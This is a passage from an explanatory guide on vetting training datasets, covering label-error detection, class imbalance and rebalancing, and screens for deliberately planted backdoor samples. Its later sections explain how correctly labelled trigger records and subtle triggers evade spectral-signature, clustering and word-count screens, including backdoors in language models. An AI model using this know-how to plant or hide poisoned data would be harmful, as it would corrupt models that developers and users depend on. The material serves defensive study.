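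Reviewers should check each record on either list instead of deleting them all. Even on the shorter list, 39% of the labels are correct, and those images include crowded scenes and other difficult cases that a model needs to learn from. Reviewers should correct or remove records where necessary and keep a copy of each original label so that someone can undo a bad correction.

Test sets of difficult examples need care because their makers often keep the examples that current models get wrong, which can include mislabelled ones. About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of the images in that half had no correct label. ImageNet-A's makers also chose images that a model got wrong, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects, and its label error rate seems no higher than ImageNet's.

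### Checking labels with only a trained model

A developer who takes over a trained model and its training data may have no practical way to train the new models that confident learning needs. Comparing the existing model's predictions with the labels won't reveal wrong labels if the model was trained long enough to memorise them.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by calculating, for each training record, how each of the model's parameters would have to change to fit the label better. The changes become very small once the model has memorised the record, but their pattern across the parameters remains. A program compares this pattern with the average for each class. If a picture of a cat has the label "dog", its pattern fits neither class well, because the picture is typical of cats and the label is typical of dogs. The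 program then changes the label to the most similar other class and calculates the pattern again. If the new label fits better, it flags the record.

The team tried the new test on small photographs with a set of labels that was about 40% wrong. The model they used had memorised 99% of the errors, so comparing its predictions with the labels found only 1% of them. The new test found 72%, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. It flagged 28.9% of the records, while 39.4% were actually mislabelled, so its count is best treated as a minimum.

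Confident learning did about as well as the new method at separating right from wrong labels in 11 tests on images. Its estimates of the error rate were closer, averaging 93% of the real rate compared with 74% for the new method, but more of its flags were false alarms. It also took about 23 minutes of computing to train four extra models, while the new method checked 5,000 images in 14 seconds. Retraining without the flagged images raised accuracy by an average of 11.6 points across 22 tests, most of which used data with far more label errors than a typical public dataset.

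The results for text are much weaker, which matters for the spam filter. Li and colleagues score a method by how often it ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The new method averaged 0.72 on text and 0.95 on images. Once the text models had memorised the wrong labels, the method usually flagged between 1% and 12% of the labels, although about 40% were wrong. The team also didn't test it on classes as poorly defined as RVL-CDIP's, where the average pattern for "letter" would include thousands of memos.

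### Language models as reviewers

Another option is to give each record and its label to a large language model and ask whether they match. This is much cheaper than hiring experts, and it avoids one weakness of confident learning because the language model has not been trained specifically on the labels it is checking. How well it works seems to depend heavily on the records.

Guo had two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, check image labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it.

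| Images | Labels that were wrong | Flagged labels that were wrong (precision) | Wrong labels found (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 11% | 68% | 47% |
| Images that eight classifiers all got wrong | 51% | 83% | 66% |
| ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard | 32% | 76% | 40% |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | Not given | 7% |

The last row depends on one person's judgement of 140 images. That person found 14 wrong labels, and the two models found only one of them. Guo also tried to correct for the models' mistakes, using error rates measured on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The corrected estimate of the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A was still only 0% to 3%, compared with the 10% the person had found. A developer should therefore measure a language model's accuracy on the same kind of records it will review.

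Language models can also be too strict. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes a panel of language models that checked English translations of Pali, an ancient Indian language. On 500 translations that a person had also judged, the panel flagged 97.4% of the faulty ones. It also flagged about a third of the good ones, so only 64.5% of the translations it flagged were faulty. The panel judged translation quality rather than class labels, but models that check labels may be too strict in the same way.

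That precision is also higher than most developers could expect, because 38% of the 500 translations were faulty. Suppose the panel checked 1,000 records, 100 of them faulty, and made mistakes at the same rates. It would catch about 97 of the faulty records and wrongly flag about 300 of the other 900, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. A firm that let the panel change labels automatically would create more errors than it removed.

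It is safer to have language models choose which records people check. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) takes this approach with two datasets that test whether programs can translate English sentences into formal logic. Human reviewers found mistakes in about 42% of the records they examined from each. The researchers then developed a way for language models to direct people to the records most likely to be wrong, which they say greatly reduced the work without making the corrections worse. When they tested language models against the corrected answers, accuracy rose by 11 to 23 points, so many of the models' apparent mistakes had been mistakes in the dataset.

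Reviewers should also check a random sample of the labels that the language model accepted, since otherwise nobody will know what it missed. If the firm's model accepts 45,000 of the 50,000 labels, and people find nine errors in 300 accepted labels chosen at random, then about 3% of the accepted labels are wrong, or around 1,350 emails.

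## Checking whether the classes are balanced

Even with correct labels, a dataset can have too few records of one class, or a mix of classes that doesn't suit the model's task. A program can count the labels in seconds, and repeating the count for each source, date and contributor takes little longer. These separate counts can expose faults that reviewers miss when they read one record at a time.

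### Counting classes within each source

The imbalance ratio is the number of records in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. If the firm's download has 40,000 legitimate emails and 10,000 spam, the ratio is 4. The developer should keep the counts as well as the ratio. A ratio of 70 is a much smaller problem when the smaller class has 10,000 records than when it has 34, as in a yeast dataset that Liu used in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026).

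Classes can be balanced in a combined dataset but very uneven within individual sources. *Development of Hybrid Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares models that classify nodules as benign or malignant, using ultrasound images from two public collections.

| Source | Benign | Malignant |
|---|---|---|
| TN5000 | 1,426 | 3,574 |
| A Kaggle collection | 1,905 | 0 |
| Total | 3,331 | 3,574 |

The overall ratio is only 1.07, but every Kaggle image is benign. A program that recognised the source and ignored the nodule could guess the commonest class in each collection:

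accuracy from source alone = (sum of the largest class count in each source) / all records

Here that is (3,574 + 1,905) / 6,905, or 79.35%, compared with 52% for always guessing "malignant". Five of the study's 11 models scored below 79.35%, and their accuracy on the combined images isn't enough to tell whether any of them used the source.

Before training a model, a developer can calculate how accurately an image's source dataset predicts its class. *Performance evaluation of reduced complexity deep neural networks* (2025) lists the class counts for 66,159 chest X-rays from ten datasets, five of which contain only COVID-19 cases. Guessing each X-ray's class from its source alone would give 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for always guessing the largest class. Dropping the five single-class datasets would fix part of this problem and remove only 9% of the COVID-19 images.

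### How a model learns the source instead of the subject

As with the autism photographs, a model can use differences between sources as a shortcut if they coincide with the classes.

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined 400 brain scans from each of four classes, three with tumours and one without. The classes were exactly equal, but the scans without tumours came from a different source. A program that used only details from the files' headers, and nothing about anatomy, separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class, so guessing gives 0.5.)

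Such a model may fail when the source no longer matches the class. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing* (2026) deliberately created the worst case by taking all the cancer images from one dataset and all the negative images from another. On a third dataset, both of its models mostly predicted cancer. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026), models trained on a popular Kaggle set of brain scans misclassified gliomas, a type of brain tumour, in images from a new source. Those gliomas may also have differed medically, so the change of source may not fully explain the errors.

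DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed that apparently accurate COVID-19 detectors relied on such differences and failed in new hospitals. They also warned that testing on outside data is not enough to rule out shortcuts.

The developer can check whether a model could recognise the sources by replacing each record's label with the name of its source and training a model to predict that name. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did this with four collections of X-rays, and the model told them apart almost perfectly. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) used three collections of mammograms and took two useful precautions, balancing the sources in each training batch and averaging the accuracy across sources so that the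 largest could not dominate the result.

Recognisable sources do no harm if each has the same mix of classes. If the mix differs, the developer can balance the classes within each source or drop the sources that have only one class, then report accuracy for each remaining source separately. Careful collection can also prevent the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between COVID-19 and other X-rays. It found them in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

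### A sudden surplus from one contributor

Counting labels by date and contributor can reveal tampering that barely changes the overall class balance. Suppose 20% of the emails in the firm's download are spam, and one new account added 400 emails in a weekend, labelling 200 of them "spam". At the usual rate, the developer would expect 80 spam labels, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 8. The account's count is 15 standard deviations higher than expected, but its 120 extra spam labels change the overall ratio of non-spam to spam only from about 4.06 to 4.00.

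Such a gap can't be due to chance, but it may have an innocent cause. For example, a mail administrator might have uploaded the contents of a spam folder. The developer should read the account's records to see whether they have something in common, such as all being newsletters from one competitor. An attacker who copies the usual mix of classes, or spreads the records over many accounts, will not show up in these counts.

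### Equal classes and representative classes

Classes are equal if each has the same number of records, and representative if their proportions match those in the data the model will be used on. If 5% of a firm's incoming mail is spam, a representative sample of 1,000 emails has only 50 spam emails.

Equal class sizes are useful for learning about a rare class or measuring how well a model handles it. If a filter catches 80% of the spam in a test, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 50 spam emails but 3.5 points with 500. Classes of equal size can still differ in how reliable their labels are, as the uneven label error rates in RVL-CDIP show.

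A final test should be representative, as should any data used to estimate probabilities (and some laws require representative data). As with flagged labels, a filter's precision depends heavily on how common the class is:

precision = (share of spam caught × share of mail that is spam) / (share of all mail that the filter flags)

Suppose a filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate mail. On a test with equal classes, its precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or 95%. In the firm's inboxes, where 5% of mail is spam, its precision is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475), or 49%, so about half of the emails the filter blocks would be legitimate.

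In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the use of SMOTE, a popular method for generating artificial records of a rare class. In 46 of the 110 applications they examined in full, the researchers had mistakenly altered the class balance of the test data as well as the training data.

### Why accuracy misleads

If a class makes up 5% of the records, a model that never predicts it is 95% accurate. The table compares such a model with one that does find the class, using 10,000 emails, 500 of them spam. The second model flags 800 emails, and half of them are spam.

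| Measure | What it shows | Never predicts spam | Flags 800 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that are right | 95% | 95% |
| Recall for spam | Share of spam that the model catches | 0% | 80% |
| Recall for legitimate mail | Share of legitimate mail that it lets through | 100% | 95.8% |
| Precision for spam | Share of flagged mail that is spam | None flagged | 50% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the two recalls | 50% | 87.9% |
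| F1 for spam | Precision and recall combined, as 2PR / (P + R) | 0 | 0.62 |

The developer should report recall and precision for every class. Balanced accuracy is a fair summary of recall, but it doesn't show that half of the flags here are wrong. Medical papers often use ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It doesn't depend on a cut-off, but it can be very high even when most flags are wrong. PR-AUC, which averages precision over different levels of recall, is more informative for rare classes. Intharah and colleagues examined 110 applications and found accuracy reported for 92 of them and PR-AUC for two.

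### Why labels come before rebalancing

Label errors distort the apparent class balance and affect the rare class most. Suppose a dataset has 9,500 negative records and 500 positive ones, and annotators mislabelled 3% of each. The dataset would then show 770 positives, of which 285 (37%) are actually negative.

| True class | Labelled negative | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 9,215 | 285 |
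| Positive | 15 | 485 |
| Total | 9,230 | 770 |

Even with an overall error rate of only 3%, 285 of the 770 records labelled positive (37%) are mislabelled. The errors also make the classes look more balanced than they are, with an apparent ratio of 12 to 1 instead of the true 19 to 1.

If the developer repeats each labelled positive 12 times to even out the classes, the 285 wrong records become 3,420. The developer should therefore check the labels before changing the balance. The imbalance makes checking easier, because 285 of the 300 errors are among the 770 labelled positives. A careful reviewer could find 95% of the errors by reading only those 770, which are less than 8% of the records.

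### Five remedies and the damage they can do

Collecting more records of the rare class is usually best, because it adds real information. But if the new records all come from one place, they create the link between source and class described above. The developer should also collect some records of the common class from that place and repeat the count by source.

Dropping records from the larger class is quick but wasteful. On the yeast data, it left Liu with about 50 of more than 2,000 training records. The model's calibration error, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and what happened, rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the tiny training set, because another model trained on equally few records did just as badly. But that model's classes were also balanced, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from losing data and how much from changing the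 balance.

Repeating records from the smaller class keeps all the data, but a model may memorise the copies. It also multiplies any poisoned records an attacker planted in that class. If each record appears 12 times, 21 poisoned records become 252, although the copies probably affect the model less than 252 different poisoned records would.

SMOTE tries to avoid exact copies. It picks a record from the rare class, finds its five nearest neighbours in that class, chooses one at random and places a new record somewhere on the line between the two:

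new record = first record + λ × (neighbour − first record), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1

If one patient is 40 with a blood pressure of 120, the neighbour is 60 with a pressure of 150, and λ is 0.3, the new "patient" is 46 with a pressure of 129. This is plausible, but the same arithmetic can produce impossible combinations of laboratory results, or a patient who is 30% pregnant. A mislabelled or poisoned record can also become the parent of many new ones. In the example with 37% wrong labels, about 60% of the new records would have at least one wrong parent if SMOTE paired records at random. (It pairs neighbours, so the real figure would differ.)

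SMOTE may also do worse than simply repeating records when they have many columns, according to a theoretical result in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026). SMOTE can compromise privacy too. Intharah and colleagues describe an attack that uses the straight lines between records to tell which records in a published file belong to real people.

Weighting leaves the records unchanged but makes mistakes on the rare class count for more during training. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a 2025 review, gives the example of a model that weighted people who died by suicide at 124/125 and everyone else at 1/125. Each person who died by suicide therefore counted as much as 124 other people, as would anyone wrongly recorded as having died that way. The review lists this weighting as a methodological problem because it distorts the predicted risks.

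The developer must set aside the test data before applying any of these remedies. Otherwise copies of test records, or new records based on them, can end up in the training data. Intharah and colleagues estimate that this mistake occurs in 37% of SMOTE applications. They cite an earlier review of more than 20 studies with almost perfect predictions of premature birth. When the reviewers split the data before rebalancing it, the predictions were no longer almost perfect.

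### Correcting probabilities for the real base rate

A model trained on balanced data learns that half of all cases are positive, so its probabilities are too high when positives are rare. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* (2024) proposes a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. The usual calculation works with odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

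corrected odds = model's odds × (real odds of a positive / odds of a positive in the training data)

Suppose the model gives an email a 0.80 probability of being spam, which is odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. In balanced training data the odds of spam are 1, but when 5% of mail is spam they are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1/19. Multiplying 4 by 1/19 gives corrected odds of about 0.21, and the corrected probability is 0.21 / 1.21, or about 0.17.

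The real base rate has to come from correctly labelled, representative data. If the developer took it from the 770 labelled positives in the earlier example, the result would be 0.25. The formula also assumes that rebalancing changed only how common each class is. This holds when a program drops or repeats records at random, but SMOTE also changes what the rare class looks like. Liu found that the formula did not correct the probabilities of models trained with SMOTE, and recommends fitting a correction to real records kept out of training.

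### Does rebalancing help at all?

The formula also shows that balanced training resembles changing the cut-off. A score of 0.5 from the balanced model corresponds to a real probability of 0.05, so flagging everything above 0.5 is like training on the original data and flagging everything above 0.05. This similarity is central to a dispute that began when *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) argued that imbalance is not a problem in itself.

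One study used logistic regression, a simple and common statistical model, to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, a model trained on the original data caught only 31% of the cancers. Rebalancing the data raised this to roughly 70–75% but also produced more false alarms. Lowering the cut-off to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, had much the same effect without rebalancing. Rebalancing hardly changed how well the model ranked patients by risk, with the ROC-AUC staying between 0.79 and 0.80.

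Rebalancing did change the predicted risk. The rebalanced models overstated the odds of cancer by a factor of about 3.7 to 4.5, close to the 4.2 expected from the base-rate formula. Doctors relying on those figures might send too many women for specialist surgery. In 24 simulated settings, rebalancing never improved the median ROC-AUC either.

Later studies tested whether this applied to other models. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms in 18 simulated settings. On average, rebalancing did not make any model's probabilities more reliable. But when only 2% of cases were positive, it improved the ranking of cases for two of the algorithms, random forests and support vector machines.

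*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested rebalancing on ten real clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Rebalancing generally did not improve how well models ranked patients by risk, and it usually made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The one exception for ranking was predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where dropping records to balance the classes raised the ROC-AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. But it also lowered the PR-AUC and raised the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, from 0.016 to 0.118. The team tested only full 1:1 balancing, and a milder adjustment might do less harm.

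*Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (Liu and Luo, 2026) provides the best evidence for treating imbalance. It compares more than 40 methods on 57 datasets. On tasks with two classes, XGBoost, a strong standard algorithm, averaged an F1 of 60.9 out of 100 without treatment. Methods that changed the weights or the training objective averaged 68.4, while those that added or dropped records averaged 60.8, about the same as no treatment. With more than two classes, even the best method gained only about one point. Liu and Luo didn't measure calibration or test moving the cut-off, so their results don't contradict those of van den Goorbergh and colleagues.

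Theory also gives some support for correcting for class imbalance. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) shows that overfitting hurts the smaller class more, and that moving the model's decision boundary further from that class can even out the errors. This supports adjusting the boundary, but not necessarily creating synthetic records or discarding real ones.

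Liu replies that the harm from SMOTE is small and easy to repair. Across five datasets, SMOTE raised the average calibration error from 0.052 to 0.061, and recalibration on held-out records cut it to 0.021. Carriero and colleagues had less success repairing probabilities, perhaps because their method only shifted all the risks up or down, while Liu's could also make them less extreme. But recalibration also removed SMOTE's gain in ranking, since ROC-AUC was 0.850 without SMOTE, 0.867 with it and 0.848 after recalibration. Liu also reports no results for a recalibrated model without SMOTE, which might have done just as well.

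Much of the disagreement comes from using different measures. In a benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE did better than no rebalancing in 83.5% of comparisons on a measure that combines the recall of both classes at a fixed cut-off. It did better in only 49.7% of comparisons on ROC-AUC and 34.3% on PR-AUC. With two strong algorithms, choosing a better cut-off worked better than SMOTE even on the first measure. SMOTE still has some use, since in an older benchmark of 104 datasets it improved the average ROC-AUC of weaker models such as single decision trees.

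For most developers, the sensible starting point is a strong model trained on the original proportions, with a cut-off based on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Weighting or SMOTE is worth adding only if it beats this model on representative test data. If the firm considers blocking a legitimate email ten times as harmful as letting spam through, it should block an email only when the odds of spam exceed 10 to 1, a probability of about 0.91. A filter trained on balanced data would give that score to emails whose real chance of being spam is about 34%.

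## Screening for samples planted on purpose

The checks so far look for records that are irrelevant, mislabelled or out of proportion, but a careful attacker can plant records that have none of these faults. Suppose someone adds 100 ordinary business emails to the 50,000 in the firm's download. Each added email is correctly labelled "legitimate" and ends with the same unusual phrase. The attacker intends the phrase to be a trigger that makes the filter let spam into the inbox.

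A random sample of 300 emails has a 45% chance of including one of the 100 planted emails, and a reviewer who read it would probably find nothing wrong. Confident learning would not flag it, because its label is right. The planted emails change the class ratio only from 3.99 to 4.00. Yet a small number of planted records can be enough to create a backdoor, as 250 documents did in language models of every tested size.

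In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed that a trigger can look natural. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. Models trained on the altered dataset were more likely to answer "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. They also found a similar weakness in models trained on unaltered ImageNet, where adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model answer "tennis ball". They argue that no method can separate planted patterns from natural ones without assuming something about the attack or about normal data. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to plant samples that violate it.

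### Spectral signatures

Two well-known screens from 2018 use a model's internal representation of each record, which is a list of numbers that one of the model's later layers computes from the record.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a trigger is a very strong clue to the attacker's chosen class, so training will amplify it. The representations of the planted records should then shift in a common direction, away from the rest of the class. Their method has six steps:

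1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
2. Collect the representations of all records with one label and calculate their average.
3. Subtract this average from each representation.
4. Find the direction, *v*, in which the results vary most.
5. Score each record by its squared projection on that direction.
6. Remove the records with the highest scores, do the same for the other classes, and train a new model on what is left.

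The score is:

score = ((representation − class average) · v)²

Real representations contain dozens or hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the class average is (2, 3) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary record at (3, 3) differs from the average by (1, 0), so its projection onto *v* is 0.6 and its score is 0.36. A planted record at (5, 7) differs by (3, 4), so its projection is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 and its score is 25.

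The team tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small photographs in each of ten classes. They took pictures from one class, added a small mark (sometimes a single pixel), and gave them another class's label. They planted 250 or 500 of these pictures in each test. Models trained on the unscreened data gave the attacker's label to 74% to 99.9% of marked test images. Screening usually removed all or nearly all of the planted pictures. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the retrained model gave the attacker's label to only 2% of marked images, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data.

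The method assumes that the planted records lie far from the others. Tran and colleagues proved that it works if

(distance between the two groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the planted share of the class and σ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. If 5% of a class is planted, the distance has to be about 11 standard deviations. If 0.25% is planted, like the 100 emails among 40,000 legitimate ones, it has to be about 49. The method can work at shorter distances, but the guarantee is weakest for the small attacks that a developer has most reason to fear.

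The developer also has to guess how many records in each class are planted, because the method removes 1.5 times the guessed number from every class. If the guess were 250, the method would remove 3,750 pictures across CIFAR-10's ten classes. If the attacker had planted 250 pictures in only one class, at least 3,500 of the removed pictures would be harmless.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) started from a similar idea in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. A model may classify two pictures as "speed limit" for different reasons, one because it shows a speed limit sign and the other because it shows a stop sign with the attacker's sticker on it. The model's internal representations of the two pictures should therefore differ.

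Their program also trains a model on the suspect data and collects the representations class by class. It compresses each one to about ten numbers and divides the class into two groups of similar records. It always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the developer then has to decide whether either is suspicious. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests:

- **Size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst about 70 to 30. When 15% of a class was planted, the smaller group usually contained about 15% of the records.
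- **Separation.** A number called the silhouette score measures how distinct the two groups are. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but the ranges overlapped, with clean classes scoring up to 0.11 and one poisoned class only 0.09.
- **Retraining.** The developer trains a new model without the suspect group and has it classify that group. If it mostly chooses some other class, the labels are probably wrong and the group may be poison. This was the most reliable test.

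In one experiment, the team added the trigger word "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive film reviews and labelled them negative. The method split the negative class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The smaller group's most typical words included the trigger as well as "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews. The method distinguished planted records from ordinary ones with 100% accuracy on these reviews and on traffic signs, and with 99.97% accuracy on handwritten digits.

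These were large attacks, with at least 10% of the target class planted, and every planted record had the wrong label. The firm's 100 emails make up only 0.25% of their class, so the program would probably split the ordinary emails in two instead of isolating the firm's. Even if it did isolate them, a retrained filter would classify them as legitimate, matching their labels, so they would pass the third test.

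### When the classic screens fail

Khaddaj and colleagues tested both screens on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks. The table covers four of these attacks and gives the accuracy on test images containing the trigger. The models classified about 87% of ordinary images correctly, so a good screen should bring accuracy on images with the trigger close to that.

| Attack | No screen | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | The team's own method |
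|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% planted | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% planted | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Correct labels, 1.5% planted | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% planted | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

Clustering made no difference to the two attacks with wrong labels, the kind it was designed for. Spectral signatures did little better against those attacks but almost eliminated the effect of the attacks with correct labels. A developer who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect could not have predicted these results.

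Settings matter as much as the choice of method. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 28 versions of spectral signatures on models that summarise computer code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. They tested three kinds of trigger, each at three poisoning rates. In six of the nine cases, the usual settings were not the best. In one case, the attack still worked every time with the usual settings but only 4% of the time with the best ones. In another, it still worked 99% of the time even with the best settings.

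No version worked in every case. Scoring records along ten or more directions worked better than using one to three when 1% of the data was planted, but fewer directions did slightly better at 5% and 10%. A developer seldom knows what share of the data was planted. Le and colleagues could identify the best settings because they knew the trigger and could test it on each retrained model.

Clustering has trouble with subtle triggers too. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the groups do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the silhouette score could not distinguish clean sets of images from sets containing triggers for natural backdoors.

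### Simpler screens for text

Text can be checked with less computation, because a program can count words without training a model. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) describes one such check, which lists words, phrases and sentences that recur unusually often and treats them as possible triggers.

Another is to look for words that are too closely tied to one label, as *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) proposes. A simple version compares the labels of the *n* records containing a phrase with those of the whole dataset:

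z = (share of the *n* records with the label − q) / √(q(1 − q) / n), where q is the label's share of all records

In the firm's download, 80% of emails are legitimate. All 100 emails with the planted phrase are legitimate, so z = (1 − 0.8) / √(0.16 / 100) = 5, a score that a single phrase would almost never reach by chance. But a harmless newsletter footer that appears in 2,000 emails, all of them legitimate, would score 22 and look much more suspicious than the planted phrase. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) addresses this problem by giving less weight to very common words, so that the screen removes fewer normal records.

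Attackers can also use several trigger words instead of one. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) considers an attacker who divides the planted records among three synonyms. Each word then appears in fewer planted records, so the developer needs a lower threshold to catch it, which also flags more harmless words.

Some triggers contain no unusual words. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a program that deletes out-of-place words from a model's input. The attack still worked more than half the time in 12 of 16 tests. When the trigger was a biblical style of writing, the attack worked at least 92% of the time on all four datasets.

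If the dataset identifies its contributors, the developer can also check who supplied the records with a rare feature. Suppose 98 of the 100 emails with the phrase came from one account, which contributed only 400 of the dataset's 50,000 emails. If the phrase were spread evenly, that account would have supplied about one of the 100. The emails are clearly connected, though the phrase may only be someone's email signature. Like counting labels by contributor, this check misses an attacker who uses many accounts.

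### False alarms

A screen that flags only 1% of records sounds precise, but 1% of ten million documents is 100,000. If 250 documents are planted and the screen catches them all, the share of flagged documents that are planted is:

250 / 100,000 = 0.25%, or one in 400

Reading every flagged document at one a minute would take about ten months of full-time work. Reading a random 1,200 of them would take 20 hours and give a 95% chance of including a planted one. Without the screen, the same chance would require reading 120,000 documents. The screen is therefore useful for choosing what to read, provided it catches the planted documents and the reader can recognise one.

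Deleting every flagged record unread is a mistake, as it is with suspected label errors, because flagged records tend to be unusual and may include much of the dataset's material in a rare dialect or on an uncommon disease. Deletion can also fail to stop the attack. In a test reported in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a screen removed 91% of the planted records, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%.

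TraceGuard is a recent screen for captioned images. It combines six measures, such as how often a phrase recurs and whether similar pictures have similar captions. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of planted records and 5.4% of clean ones, and it performed far better than the older screens in the comparison. But in tests that varied the share of planted records in one attack, TraceGuard missed them at every share tested below 5%.

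Screens also flag records in clean datasets. TraceGuard removed 5–10% of the data in clean datasets from a single source and 20% in a clean dataset from mixed sources, the kind most aggregators publish. Zhao and colleagues tested three screens on four clean question-and-answer datasets. Two screens that group similar records kept only 52% and 57% of the data in their worst cases, while the team's own screen, which scores each record separately, kept 97% on average. A flagged record is therefore worth checking, but the flag is weak grounds for accusing its contributor.

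### Why content checks need support

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poison that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. They conclude that developers need to combine provenance checks, audits of the whole dataset and tests of the trained model. Checking provenance limits who could have planted anything, even if the records look ordinary. Testing the trained model targets the planted behaviour directly, but the team's own tests detected it only some of the time and did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

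The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent years on such tests in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. The programme studied finished models and did not cover the search for planted records, because many organisations receive a model without its training data. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to detect a backdoor.

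Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably changes the model's answers. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

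The report also describes the limits of these achievements. A detector built for images often failed on text. Many models had "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted, such as associating cows with grass. These are hard to distinguish from deliberate ones. Nobody could be certain of having removed a backdoor completely. Reese and colleagues call the problem unsolved for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea. They recommend several layers of defence, including careful sourcing of data and monitoring after release.

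A planted backdoor may also have side effects that ordinary tests can detect. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers from language models without their training data, found that some backdoored models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness. Because only some did, a normal score does not rule out a backdoor.

### Training with and without a suspect source

A developer who has the training data can train one model on all of it and another, with the same settings, on everything except the suspect source, then compare the two models. Comparing their overall accuracy would not reveal a backdoor. Most of TrojAI's teams could not run this test.

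If the planted records have wrong labels, the model trained without them will probably predict different labels for them, as in the retraining test for activation clustering. If the labels are correct, the developer needs a candidate trigger to test. The firm could take the phrase shared by the 100 emails and add it to 200 spam emails from its own inboxes. If the filter trained on everything lets 150 of them through, and the filter trained without the suspect account's emails lets through 10, then the account's emails have caused the filter to treat the phrase as a sign of legitimate email, whether or not anyone intended it. The firm should train each filter several times, since results vary slightly between runs.

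If both filters respond to the phrase in the same way, the phrase may be harmless, or the attacker may have planted it in other sources too. Without a candidate trigger, the comparison is unlikely to reveal poisoned samples that are correctly labelled.

The method in the last column of the earlier table extends this idea to every record. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models, each on a random part of the data, and estimated how much each record affected the models' answers on the others. They then removed the records that most strongly reinforced one another, assuming that the trigger was the strongest pattern in the data. Few developers could train that many models, but a spam filter may train in minutes, so the firm could retrain it without each source in turn. For a large language model, even one extra training run may cost more than replacing the suspect source.

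## Deciding whether to accept the dataset

The checks usually give mixed results. A dataset can have a well-documented origin but thousands of wrong labels, or accurate labels but an anonymous uploader. The developer has to use these results to decide whether to accept the dataset, repair it, restrict its use or reject it.

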